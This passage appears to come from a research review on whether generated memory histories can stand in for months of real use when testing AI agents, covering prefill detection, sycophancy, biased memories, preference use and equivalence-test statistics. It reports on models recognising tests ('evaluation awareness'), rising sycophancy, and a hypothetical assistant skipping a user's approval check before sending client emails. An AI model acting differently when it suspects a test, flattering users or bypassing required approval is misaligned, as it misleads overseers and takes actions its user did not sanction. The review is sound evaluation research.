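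To test what the model's report of a prefill depends on, researchers replaced its internal representation of the first prompt with the one it forms for the haggis prompt. They could do this after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model had assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to its answer containing a prefill. After the swap, this probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse swap made the model report nonexistent prefills at some stage of the process in all eight subjects tested.

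The model seems to compare its answer with what it intended to say when it read the prompt. The researchers split the swap into two parts. Swapping only the part carried by the internal signals for entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, while swapping the rest reproduced the whole effect. A foreign history could therefore change an agent's uncertainty even if the agent, when asked, said that the history was its own.

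This might matter when researchers repeat a probe many times. In the example of the two caterers, the less likely one comes up in 10 percent of attempts instead of 2 percent. If a foreign history left the agent less certain in this way, rare mistakes would look more common than after a lived history. But G. and Lindsey measured token probabilities, which may not translate into decisions about whom to email or what to order.

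### From replies in a conversation to retrieved records

Most of these experiments changed the assistant's side of a conversation already in the prompt. Retrieved records, by contrast, often appear under a heading that identifies them as memories. The agent may read the original words as a quotation, or it may see only a note that replaced them.

| What the agent reads | Nearest evidence | How well it covers this case |
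|---|---|---|
| Old sessions, replayed as the agent's own turns | Wang and colleagues' fabricated replies, and G. and Lindsey's text in assistant turns | Fairly well, though the tests were much shorter than months of use |
| A transcript that a search has found, quoted in the prompt | G. and Lindsey's text in a user's message or without chat formatting | Partly for entropy, and not at all for resistance |
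| A log of tool calls | Wang and colleagues' coding records | Partly, if the log appears as the agent's own turns |
| A first-person note, such as "I sent the email without showing Dorota" | None | Untested |
| A third-person note, such as "Dorota wants to see client emails first" | None | Untested |

The entropy results are the best evidence that the findings may extend to quoted transcripts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions had lower entropy on its own text even in a user's message or without any chat formatting, although the gap was largest in assistant turns. The effect also depends on training. After the first stage of post-training, a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 showed it only in assistant turns, but after preference training it appeared in the other formats too. G. and Lindsey caution that they didn't test prompts that mix a model's own text with tool outputs and retrieved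 documents, as an agent's prompts usually do.

There is less reason to expect these effects with notes. A line such as "Kettle Lane, £14 a head" has hardly any style to recognise, and it leaves out Dorota's original message, so the agent can't compare the reply with what it would have said. A first-person note might have more influence because it describes the agent's own actions, but that is a guess. Cheng and colleagues tested systems that store notes and found that the source of the conversations mattered, but they measured only whether the answers were right.

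Consolidation can also hide where a record came from. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a claim from outside can reappear as the agent's own experience. If researchers stream a synthetic history through the target agent's memory-writing process, the agent writes notes in its own words about sessions it never took part in.

A lived store can also contain text that the agent's current model didn't write. In some systems, a separate model writes all the notes. If the developer upgraded the agent's main model in April, its predecessor wrote every reply from January to March. A synthetic store should therefore be compared with the lived store it replaces, which may itself be partly off-policy. For an agent that keeps only third-person notes written by a separate model, who wrote the replies may matter little beyond its effect on the notes' content. It could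 matter much more for an agent that reads old transcripts.

Missing sources can also reveal that a record is synthetic. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares memory systems, several of which link entries to their sources. Supermemory, for example, keeps the passage behind each memory, and Hindsight links each fact to where it came from. If a generator writes notes for such a system but not the sessions behind them, an agent that tries to trace a note to its source will find nothing.

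A more direct experiment would test whether an agent can tell its own stored records from generated ones. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple design in which the model either reads a pair of words or receives one word and supplies the second, then later says whether each second word came from outside or from itself. To adapt this to a memory store, researchers could draw half the records from the agent's own sessions and half from a generator, all in the same format.

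### When a history looks like a test

An agent that notices something artificial in its history might also conclude that the current task is a test. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. Wang and colleagues consider it a direct threat to the validity of evaluations and cite 2025 work by Needham and colleagues that documents it in leading models.

Results from one experiment suggest that a model can suspect a test without noticing that someone has altered its text. On questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted 87 percent of the tampering with its reasoning, up from 49 percent on everyday questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the tampering fell from 67 to 53 percent. When it objected openly, it blamed itself or the question, remarking in one case that "this seems to be a test statement about power-seeking".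 It almost never suggested that someone else had written the text.

Wang and colleagues gave models the first part of 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent was doing something seriously wrong. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct in about 94 percent of cases, and Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, in about 58 percent. These rates alone don't show whether newer models behave better, are better at recognising misconduct, or are better at noticing that they didn't write the transcript or that they are in an evaluation.

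The same problem would arise if researchers loaded a history full of skipped checks and Dorota's assistant still showed her the next email. The assistant might be reliably careful, or it might have found the history suspicious. An agent may recognize that a history was written to study safety if it contains a run of harmful requests, or a user whose every message sets up a later problem. If suspicion makes the agent more careful, the study will underestimate the harm from long use. Suspicion could also make the agent less careful if it treats the whole situation as role-play. Wang and colleagues raise a similar possibility about text in exaggerated styles, such as pirate talk.

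Nobody seems to have measured how often a supplied history leads an agent to suspect it is being tested. Searching the agent's replies for remarks about tests would probably miss many cases, because models that could identify a replaced reply when asked almost never mentioned it otherwise.

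## How real and synthetic histories compare in their effect on behaviour

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly compares lived and synthetic histories. Researchers would have an agent work with real users for several months, generate histories that imitate those months, and give the same probes to agents with each kind of history. The closest studies compare real conversations with unrelated ones, or compare different ways of giving an agent the same invented facts.

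### Two weeks with 38 students

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 students from 11 US colleges sent their everyday questions to the researchers' chatbot for about two weeks. Each student sent between 14 and 277 queries, with an average of 90. The average conversation was 34,416 tokens long, about a quarter of one day in Zou's simulation. At that rate, Dorota's 180 days would produce roughly 440,000 tokens instead of 23 million, though she might write more to an assistant that handles her email and orders.

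The researchers then tested how readily models sided with the user. They took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and had ChatGPT shorten them. In one, a traveller with a visa spends a 17-hour layover in a hotel while a friend without one has to stay in the airport. Five models answered the questions, and GPT-4o labelled an answer sycophantic if nothing in it suggested that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5 percent of a sample.

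Each model answered with no history and with three kinds of history:

- *Real conversations* between a participant and GPT-4.1 Mini.
- *Synthetic conversations* from UltraChat, which the researchers joined at random until they matched the length of a participant's conversation.
- *Memory profiles* of up to 20 sentences about a participant's personality, which a model distilled from the real conversation.

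The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without a history, then the change in percentage points with each kind of history. The study names three models that became more sycophantic with the synthetic conversations, and a dash marks the other two models.

| Model | No history | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations | Memory profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | – | +2 | +33 |
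| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | – | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

The changes come from a regression,

y = β₁c + β₂cu + β₃cm + β₄cl + β₅cml + task + ε

where y is 1 for a sycophantic answer and c is 1 if the model had a history. The user's rating of how well the model guessed their personality is u, while m and l are 1 for men and liberals. The table's changes are values of β₁. As the formula is written, β₁ describes participants who were neither men nor liberal, and there were only eight of them. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but a sample of 38 people could hide fairly large ones.

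### Why similar results don't show that the histories are equivalent

Of the five models, only GPT-4.1 Mini had written its side of the real conversations. It became 4 points more sycophantic with its own history and 5 points more sycophantic with the synthetic one. The synthetic history used UltraChat conversations, which were short exchanges, mostly about facts and writing tasks, that didn't imitate the participants or include anything about a particular user. The likeliest reason they had nearly the same effect as two weeks of someone's real questions is that both put a lot of text before the request for advice. If the probe reacts mainly to the amount of text, its results can't show whether a synthetic history is a good substitute for a real one.

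The real histories given to the other four models contained real user messages, but the replies were GPT-4.1 Mini's rather than the models' own. The researchers removed exchanges that mentioned GPT or ChatGPT, but acknowledge that the results might differ if another model had held the conversations. An on-policy history, in which each model had written its own replies, could have affected those four models differently.

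Llama 4 Scout showed the largest gap between real and synthetic conversations, at 10 points. But it produced gibberish with 55 percent of the synthetic conversations and 38 percent of the real ones. The researchers excluded those conversations, which left about 17 synthetic and 24 real ones. If long conversations caused most of the failures, the two remaining sets may no longer have matched in length.

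Equal averages could also hide differences between questions. A model might excuse the traveller only after reading the real history and a rude dinner guest only after reading the synthetic one, yet have the same overall rate in both cases. Comparing the results for each question would reveal this.

### The same conversations as a memory profile

The form of a history mattered more than its source for three of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy rose by 12 points with the real conversation and by 45 with a short profile distilled from it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points.

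Part of this probably comes from the prompt. When the researchers gave the model a profile, they also told it to use the user's personality traits in its answer, and they suggest this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. They didn't test the instruction with an empty or generic profile, which would have separated the two effects.

They also made no profiles from the synthetic conversations, so the comparison most relevant to agents that store notes is missing. A generated history of Dorota might have the same effect as her real one when a model reads the full conversations, but still lead to a profile that wrongly calls her unusually patient or sure of herself. If profiles influence behaviour as much as these results suggest, a small error in one could matter more than many errors in the conversations behind it.

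The study's second test depended on information that random conversations couldn't supply. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each proposed policies on political topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a participant's conversation, and the participants rated how closely the answers matched their own views. Having the conversation made no significant difference on average. But the match improved by 0.20 points out of 4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini with each step up, on a five-step scale, in how accurately the model had guessed the participant's politics.

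Participants gave different ratings to the two answers in 48 percent of pairs. Some of that is probably ordinary variation, but how much is unknown because the study had no pairs in which both answers came without a history.

The researchers didn't run this test with synthetic conversations. UltraChat would presumably have had no effect on average, because its conversations don't reflect any particular person's politics. A history generated from a persona could be worse, because the agent could adapt its answers to the wrong views. Atif and colleagues found that fewer than half of GPT-4o's personas expressed their assigned values.

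### Memories written directly and memories learned in conversation

Dabas and colleagues compared two ways of giving an agent the same memories. Each of their 105 scenarios combines five or six memories of a user's private life with a professional task. In one scenario, the user skims novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue using a tool that can check the data quickly or comprehensively. The memories shouldn't affect which check the agent chooses. A control condition used neutral memories of the same format and length.

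For each set of memories, the researchers measured the share r of important settings that moved from the agent's choice without memories to a worse one. The effect of the irrelevant trait is

Δ = r(biased memories) − r(neutral memories)

In the direct version, the prompt contained every memory word for word, so the agent could see that the skimming concerned novels. Across eight models, Δ was between 0.33 and 0.78.

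In the other version, a language model played the user and worked each memory into a conversation with the target agent. A memory system (Mem0, MemPalace or SimpleMem) then decided what to store and what to retrieve. This version is close to a self-played history with streamed loading, while the direct version resembles notes that a generator writes and a program loads in bulk. The biased memories still made the settings much worse than the neutral memories did, with every model and memory system.

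The agent read different text in the two versions, though. Dabas and colleagues found that the memory systems often dropped the personal context and stored a general preference, then retrieved that preference because it superficially resembled the task. Suppose Dorota mentions that on holiday she always takes the first restaurant with a free table. A generator's note could include the holiday, but a memory system might store only "prefers the fastest option". Her assistant might then read that line just before sending a client a contract.

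Carefully written notes could therefore make an agent look better at ignoring irrelevant traits than it would be with notes from its own memory system. But a memory system may also fail to retrieve a trait, which removes that trait's influence. The two effects could cancel out in an overall rate, so researchers who compare a written store with a streamed one should also check what the agent retrieved.

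Language models wrote the memories and played the users in both versions, so neither includes a real person's history. The experiment compares loading methods and can't show how often real memories have such effects.

### Memories written with the test in view

The generator in that study had access to the task and the tool's settings when it wrote the memories, much as many pipelines start from a test question. Dabas and colleagues measured how much this access mattered by giving each scenario memories that were written for another scenario about the same trait and shared no words with the task.

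| Model | Memories written for the task | Memories from another scenario | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.742 | 0.632 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.430 | 0.177 | 41% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's response depended on memories that matched the test. In a separate check, presumably on a different model, replacing shared words with synonyms lowered the effect from 0.331 to 0.237. Real users don't know which probes researchers will use, so a lived history contains such matches only by chance. If the generator has access to the probes, the same personality could have a much larger effect in the synthetic history than in the lived one, even if every memory is plausible.

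A small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect. Judging a long history by its average quality is therefore risky, because a few memorable lines about Dorota's impatience might outweigh hundreds of ordinary sessions.

Dabas and colleagues also found that biased memories shifted the internal signals of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in the same direction as an explicit instruction, such as one to favour speed. When they pushed the signals the other way, the model returned to the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. A description of someone's habits can therefore work partly like an instruction to the agent. It may matter a great deal whether a history describes Dorota as being in a hurry on one occasion or as always being in a hurry, though this experiment didn't compare the two.

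The neutral memories had little effect on tool settings, whereas unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by up to 15 points in the other study. The studies shared only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used very different amounts of text. Still, the contrast suggests that researchers can't assume filler is harmless for every probe.

### Remembering a preference without acting on it

Two histories could also give an agent the same facts and still produce different behaviour. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 1,000 preferences of 50 invented people in two ways. In the recall test, for example, a user with a pollen allergy asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the action test, the same user asks for a place and a packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning pollen. The agent takes each test in a separate session, so that one can't serve as a reminder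 for the other.

They then calculated

utilisation rate = preferences that pass both tests / preferences that pass the recall test

These are some of the results when the user had stated the preference openly. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for the last two systems.

| System | Recall | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash with the whole history in its prompt | 99.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o with the whole history in its prompt | 99.0% | 37.9% |
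| Self-RAG, which decides when to search | 94.2% | 62.1% |
| MemoryOS, which manages several levels of memory | 93.5% | 46.3% |

Self-RAG and MemoryOS received the same conversations and used the same model to answer. Their utilisation rates differ by nearly 16 percentage points even though their recall differs by less than one, so a recall test would have shown almost no difference between the two stores.

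The action test may be a little too strict. An agent passes only if its answer reflects the preference better than the same model's answer without a memory, so it can fail when that baseline answer was already suitable. This could lower the utilisation rates, but it should affect Self-RAG and MemoryOS about equally.

Feng and colleagues also wrote three versions of each person's history, in which the same facts appeared as open statements, as side details in another request, or only as clues in the user's behaviour. For example, the user with the allergy might say so, ask for help with an email that mentions sneezing, or describe watery eyes on windy days and ask for tablets that don't cause drowsiness. The rest of the history and the tests stayed the same.

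| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Recall | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open statement | 99.5% | 71.9% |
| Side detail | 56.1% | 47.1% |
| Behavioural clues | 80.9% | 52.2% |

The model behaves differently with each of these three synthetic histories of the same people. Some of the fall in utilisation may come from a change in which preferences the model recalled, since the utilisation rate covers only recalled preferences. The fall in recall doesn't have that problem, and it gives a rough idea of how much a generator can inflate recall if its users state facts more openly than real people do. Feng and colleagues believe that most users reveal their preferences indirectly, while asking for help with something else.

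With Mem0, the agent recalled a preference but failed to act on it in 722 cases. In 31 percent of these, it acted correctly once it received the original conversation, so the search had failed. In 53 percent, it needed a plain statement of the preference, and in the remaining 16 percent, even that didn't help. When users had stated preferences openly, failed searches caused nearly half of the errors. A search may miss a relevant preference when the request doesn't resemble the stored record, such as when a user with an allergy asks for a picnic spot.

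Agents had the lowest utilisation rates for preferences about health and therapy, although they recalled the therapy-related ones better than any other kind. Researchers interested in these preferences therefore can't use recall as a stand-in for behaviour.

All of these histories were synthetic. Feng and colleagues expect a wider gap between recall and action with real ones, because real conversations are noisier and more fragmented. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Real users may mention an allergy many times over six months, which would give a search more chances to find it.

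### Real tool logs and programmed worlds

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared real and synthetic records of agents at work. The real records came from six kinds of task, including web browsing, software engineering and database queries, and people wrote 2,496 questions about them. The synthetic records came from TextWorld and BabyAI, two simulated environments in which an agent explores rooms and handles objects. A program worked out the best moves, added random mistakes, and generated another 1,200 questions with known answers.

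Across 15 memory methods, those that answered more questions correctly on the real records also tended to do so on the synthetic ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the synthetic records are a faithful proxy for the real ones. The result is encouraging, but it applies to synthetic histories from programmed worlds, where software enforces rules such as needing a key to open a locked door. A language model that writes a tool log invents the result of every action, and those results may be inconsistent. The study also tested memory within single tasks rather than over months with one user.

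Zhao and colleagues then had one agent carry out tasks with six of the memory methods. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed in TextWorld and in Spider2, a set of realistic database tasks.

| Memory method | TextWorld (synthetic) | Spider2 (real) |
|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent, the researchers' own | 51.5 | 26.2 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 47.5 | 23.5 |
| Embedding search | 37.5 | 21.4 |
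| MemoryBank | 31.5 | 17.2 |
| Mem0 | 30.0 | 15.6 |
| HippoRAG, which searches a graph of linked facts | 27.5 | 23.8 |

Five of the methods rank in the same order in both columns, but HippoRAG moves from last in the synthetic environment to second in the real one. A developer who relied on TextWorld would have rejected HippoRAG. The tasks differ in subject as well as origin, so the cause may be that databases and room exploration need different kinds of memory.

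Question scores and task success were closely correlated in these tests, at 0.96 in TextWorld and 0.98 in Spider2. This is compatible with the gap that Feng and colleagues found, because methods with better recall can complete more tasks even if agents don't use everything they recall. The tasks also differ. An agent needs the right table to finish a database query, but it can recommend a picnic spot without taking someone's hay fever into account.

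Mem0's performance also depended heavily on the content of the history. It was among the best systems at acting on preferences from conversations, but came last on Spider2. Results from synthetic chat may therefore be weak evidence about an agent whose memory consists largely of tool logs.

### A preprint on experience and synthetic memory

ClawSouls, a company that develops a specification for agent memory called Soul Spec, announced a 2026 preprint called *Experiential vs Synthetic Memory in Long-Running AI Agents*. The study is designed to compare coding agents that have memories of a project, reference material, both, or neither, on tasks such as diagnosing bugs and reviewing code. The reference material is its synthetic memory, and consists of documentation, search results and summaries of good practice rather than an invented past.

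In its preprint announcement, ClawSouls claims that project memories helped most with tasks that require causal reasoning, but gives no figures. An index lists what appears to be the same preprint, by Tom Lee, as a position paper that presents an experiment design, based on a two-week case study. The company says its own specification already supports the distinction between the two kinds of memory, so it has a stake in the findings. Without published results, its claims are best treated as hypotheses.

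### The studies side by side

| Study | What was real | What was synthetic | Duration | Behaviour measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | 38 students' conversations with GPT-4.1 Mini, and profiles made from them | Unrelated conversations of the same length | Two weeks | Siding with the user, and matching the user's politics | Similar increases in sycophancy for some models, and much larger ones with profiles for three |
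| Dabas and colleagues | No user histories | Memories written directly, or worked into conversations with the agent | No simulated period | Choice of tool settings | Irrelevant traits worsened settings with both methods |
| Feng and colleagues | No user histories | Conversations of 50 invented people, in three versions | Many sessions, with no fixed period | Recall of preferences and action on them | Agents often recalled preferences without acting on them |
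| Zhao and colleagues | Records of agents on six kinds of task | Records from two programmed environments | Single tasks | Answers about the records, and task success | Similar rankings on questions, but one of six methods changed place on tasks |
| Lee | Memories of a software project | Documentation, search results and summaries | Two-week case study | Coding tasks | An experiment design, with no published figures |

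## Testing a substitute, and histories that are partly lived

Suppose researchers run the missing experiment and find that assistants like Dorota's skip the check before sending a client email 16 percent of the time after six months of real work, but 28 percent of the time after a synthetic history of the same length. The substitute has failed, but the cause could be the events, the replies another model wrote for the assistant, or the way the history entered the store.

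### Separating the causes

A factorial experiment separates these causes by testing every combination of them. Three factors with two settings each give eight kinds of history.

| Events and user messages | Agent's turns | Loaded at once | Streamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Target agent | Lived sessions copied into an empty store | Lived history |
| Real | Another model | Real logs copied into the store | Real logs passed through the memory writer |
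| Generated | Target agent | Self-played sessions copied into the store | Self-played history |
| Generated | Another model | Synthetic history, bulk loaded | Synthetic history, streamed |

Loading is the easiest factor to isolate, because researchers can load the same sessions in one pass or session by session. If the store keeps notes, the agent's own memory writer should produce them in both cases. Otherwise the source of the notes may differ as well as the loading method.

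To isolate the effect of the agent's turns, researchers can compare a self-played history with a streamed synthetic one made from the same plan. The simulated user's messages in the two histories will diverge after the opening lines because they respond to different replies. Freezing the messages prevents this but can bias the results. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated users, tried giving a model either the user messages from another model's conversation or the whole conversation with only the last reply left to write. The effects were large and went in both directions, so subtracting a fixed bias can't correct for such reuse.

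Using another model's turns may distort the results less when a study only ranks agents. In *TurnWise* (2026), having a weaker model write the earlier replies changed the models' scores but usually not their order. Such turns might therefore be more acceptable for comparing which of two assistants is more careless than for measuring how often an assistant is careless.

Comparing a lived history with a self-played one isolates the effect of the events and the user's messages, but these combine the user's style, routine and plot. A further condition could separate style from routine and plot. If a generator rewords a real log without changing what happens, any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

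### The cells that are hard to fill

A lived history needs real users and six months. Keeping the users' messages from old logs and having the target agent write new replies would be easier, but some messages would no longer fit, because users react to what their agent has just done. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7 percent of multi-turn sessions with an agent, and 36 percent of the corrections came after the agent had used a tool. If Dorota wrote "no, the boardroom" because an older assistant had booked the wrong room, her message makes no sense after the target agent has booked the right one.

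*Tokengeist* (2026), a study of how agents use earlier turns, found that a model may need extra instructions to follow the record in such a replay. The researchers copied the users' messages and the tools' results from recorded conversations and had a model regenerate every assistant turn, requiring each to be a tool call or a reply, as in the original. For 16.4 to 20.2 percent of turns, every candidate was the wrong type, so they had to add an instruction to get the right one. Typically, the model called a tool where the original assistant had asked the user for a missing detail.

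A simulator based on a recorded user could respond to the new replies. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests such simulators by replaying coding sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions that the real user objected to and the other told to avoid them. The score depends on how often the second agent does better than the first, so a simulator that only reproduced the recorded complaints should score badly. Even with a good simulator, the user's messages are still generated, though from better material than a persona.

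Developers could avoid replay by staggering a model upgrade. They would move a random half of their users to the new model in January and the rest in July, then give the new model the same probes with both groups' stores. All the stores would come from real users, but half would contain the new model's replies and half its predecessor's. The comparison would measure the whole effect of having had a different assistant, including the effect on what users chose to say to it.

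A cheaper experiment could use only four of the eight cells. Suppose these are the rates of skipped checks:

- 28 percent with a synthetic history loaded at once
- 24 percent when researchers stream it
- 19 percent when the target agent writes its own turns
- 16 percent with a lived history

The 12-point gap then divides into 4 points for loading, 5 for the agent's turns and 3 for the user's side, but this division may depend on the order of the steps. For example, streaming might change the rate by 4 points for another model's conversations but only 1 point for the agent's own, and only the full design would show that difference.

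Another useful test is to stream a copy of the lived sessions into an empty store. If the agent behaves differently with this store than with the original, streaming has failed to reproduce something that real use adds, such as access counts.

### What a classifier can find

Before running any probes, researchers can check whether software can distinguish the real sessions from the synthetic ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a method in which researchers label the real sessions 0 and the synthetic ones 1, shuffle them, and set some aside for testing. They then train a classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on the test sessions. If both kinds come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be near 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test sessions. With 400 test sessions, that is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60 percent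 would be strong evidence of a difference. Each user's sessions must all go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise individual users.

The classifier can also help researchers find faults in the synthetic histories. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review of such tests, notes that the classifier's estimates provide information about where two datasets differ. Researchers can sort the test sessions by how confidently the classifier labels them synthetic and read the highest-ranked ones. They might find that every simulated user writes in full sentences, or that no session ends with an unanswered question.

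But a high score doesn't mean the substitute has failed. A classifier could tell synthetic logs from real ones with 99 percent accuracy because the generator never makes typos, even if Dorota's assistant orders the same lunch with either history. Researchers can test whether the typos matter by correcting them in the real logs and running the probes again.

A score near chance doesn't prove success either. Suppose a history contains both of Dorota's lapses but only four of her routine client emails, instead of 40. Each session might look real, so a classifier that reads sessions one at a time could find nothing wrong. But any search that returned five of those six emails would include a lapse.

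Classifying whole histories would reveal missing routine more easily, but there are far fewer histories than sessions. With 50 histories of each kind and half of them set aside for testing, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 7 points, so a score of 60 percent could easily be luck. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes these tests as unsuitable for small datasets, partly because the data used for training can't also be used for testing. Classifying only the records that the agent retrieves for the probes may be more informative, since other records can't directly affect its answers.

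### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

The claim to test is that behaviour with the two kinds of history differs by less than a set margin. An ordinary significance test instead assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

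An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and requires the data to rule this out. The usual method, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists, is to run two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the synthetic rate is too high by at least the margin, and the second that it is too low by at least as much. If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5 percent level, the histories count as equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

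Here are three invented results with a margin of 5 points, treating every probe as independent:

| Probes per arm | Checks skipped, lived | Checks skipped, synthetic | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 22% | −3 to 15 points | Inconclusive |
| 1,164 | 16% | 17% | −1.5 to 3.5 points | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 16% | 17.5% | 0.6 to 2.4 points | Different, but by less than the margin |

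The difference in the smallest study is not significant (p = 0.28), but this doesn't show that the synthetic history worked as well as the lived one. The synthetic history could still be making the assistant skip the check nearly twice as often. The largest study finds a significant difference that is too small to matter.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, and no general rule sets it. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how large an effect would have to be to change a decision. Drug testing has a convention that the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio between a test product and the reference must lie between 0.80 and 1.25, but agent memory has no equivalent. Researchers can instead compare the margin with the effect that the history is meant to reveal. If they want to show that skipped checks rise from 6 percent on the first day to 16 percent after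 six months, a 5-point margin would allow half of that rise to come from the use of a substitute.

The probes must also be able to detect a bad substitute. Unrelated conversations made GPT-4.1 Mini about as sycophantic as its own real conversations did, so almost any long history might pass an equivalence test for sycophancy. A study should include a deliberately poor substitute, such as random chats of the same length, and check that it fails.

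### How many histories the test needs

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a set of online tools for planning clinical trials, give this formula for the number of independent observations in each arm:

n = 2 × [Φ⁻¹(α) + Φ⁻¹(β/2)]² × π(100 − π) / d²

Here π is the true rate in percent, d is the margin in percentage points, and α is the risk of declaring equivalence when the difference is as large as the margin. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of declaring equivalence when the rates are truly the same. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With a 16 percent rate, a 5-point margin, 5 percent error and 90 percent power,

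n = 2 × (−1.645 − 1.645)² × 16 × 84 / 25 ≈ 1,164

so each arm needs about 1,164 independent probes. The formula assumes that the two true rates are identical. If the synthetic history really raises the rate by 2 points, which is well within the margin, the chance of passing falls from 90 percent to about 61 percent. Since few substitutes will be perfect, researchers should plan for a larger sample.

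Twenty probes given to agents with the same history are not twenty independent observations. If Dorota's store happens to contain a vivid lapse, it may affect several of them. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between histories. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by

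1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of probes per history. With 20 probes and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each arm then needs 1,164 × 2.9 ≈ 3,376 probes, or about 169 histories.

Adding probes to each history helps only up to a point:

| Probes per history | Histories per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,164 |
| 5 | 326 |
| 20 | 169 |
| 100 | 127 |
| No limit | 117 |

The number of histories needed also depends heavily on the correlation. With 20 probes per history, each arm needs 114 histories at a correlation of 0.05 and 280 at 0.2. Zou's results imply a correlation of about 0.12 if each of the twelve facts in a history counts as one probe, but they cover only three histories, far too few for a reliable estimate.

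Ignoring the correlation would make results look much more precise than they are. At a factor of 2.9, the true standard error is 1.7 times what a simple calculation gives. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found ratios between 1.10 and 3.05 on three existing language-model tests with related questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, criticizes evaluations for mostly reporting a single number without an error bar.

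A total of 169 histories can also support only a claim about the average across the 20 probes, but the substitution claim covers each probe. Testing each probe separately, with one attempt per history, would take 1,164 histories per arm.

The lived arm costs more because it needs 169 people to use an agent for six months. Researchers could recruit fewer people and generate more synthetic histories. With 100 lived histories, they would need about 550 synthetic ones for the same precision. With fewer than 85, no number of synthetic histories would be enough.

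They could also generate one synthetic history to match each real user and compare each pair. If the results within pairs had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would halve the variance, so about 85 pairs would be enough. (Miller puts the reduction at a third in an example with this correlation, but his own formula gives a half.) The actual correlation between results from real histories and their synthetic matches is unknown.

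### Four ways to make a history partly lived

Between a fully synthetic history and a lived one, there are constructions that repair some faults at a lower cost than waiting.

The simplest way to make a partly lived history is to stream generated sessions through the agent's own memory writer. The generator produces transcripts but no notes, and a program sets the system's clock to the date of each session before passing it to the memory writer. The store then contains a realistic number of notes and the system's own mistakes, including any damage from repeated rewriting. But another model still wrote the assistant's replies, and the users are as uniform and tidy as the generator made them. The access counts also stay mostly at zero.

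In a self-played history, the generator writes only the plan and each session's opening message. The target agent answers using its memory, a simulated user responds, and the session continues until the task is done or the user gives up. The memory writer then updates the store, and the next session starts with the updated store. Self-play puts the agent's own decisions into the history, which matters because memory systems can rank differently when tested on their own conversations than on another model's. It also fills in the access counts, because the agent searches its store as it works.

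Self-play doesn't make the simulated user more realistic, who may still be too patient and too forthcoming. It can also produce events that contradict the plan. If Dorota's assistant orders from the wrong caterer in June, a plan written in advance will still have the partners enjoying lunch from the right one. A program has to update the simulated inbox and calendar to reflect the mistake, and the planner has to revise the following days.

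Researchers with access to real logs can keep the events and replace the private details. They give each name, company, address and account number a substitute that stays the same in every session and file. They shift all the dates by the same number of whole weeks, which preserves weekdays and the gaps between dates. Then they stream the edited sessions through the memory writer. This keeps the way people type, and the chores, abandoned plans and bad moods that generators tend to leave out.

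But the editing can change what a record means. If a program disguises the supplier by changing Kettle Lane's price from £14 a head to £12, lunch for twelve falls below Paul's limit, and the approval request in the log no longer makes sense. An unusual series of events may also identify someone even without names. The assistant's turns still come from whichever model was in use at the time, a limitation that Williams and colleagues accept in their forecasts.

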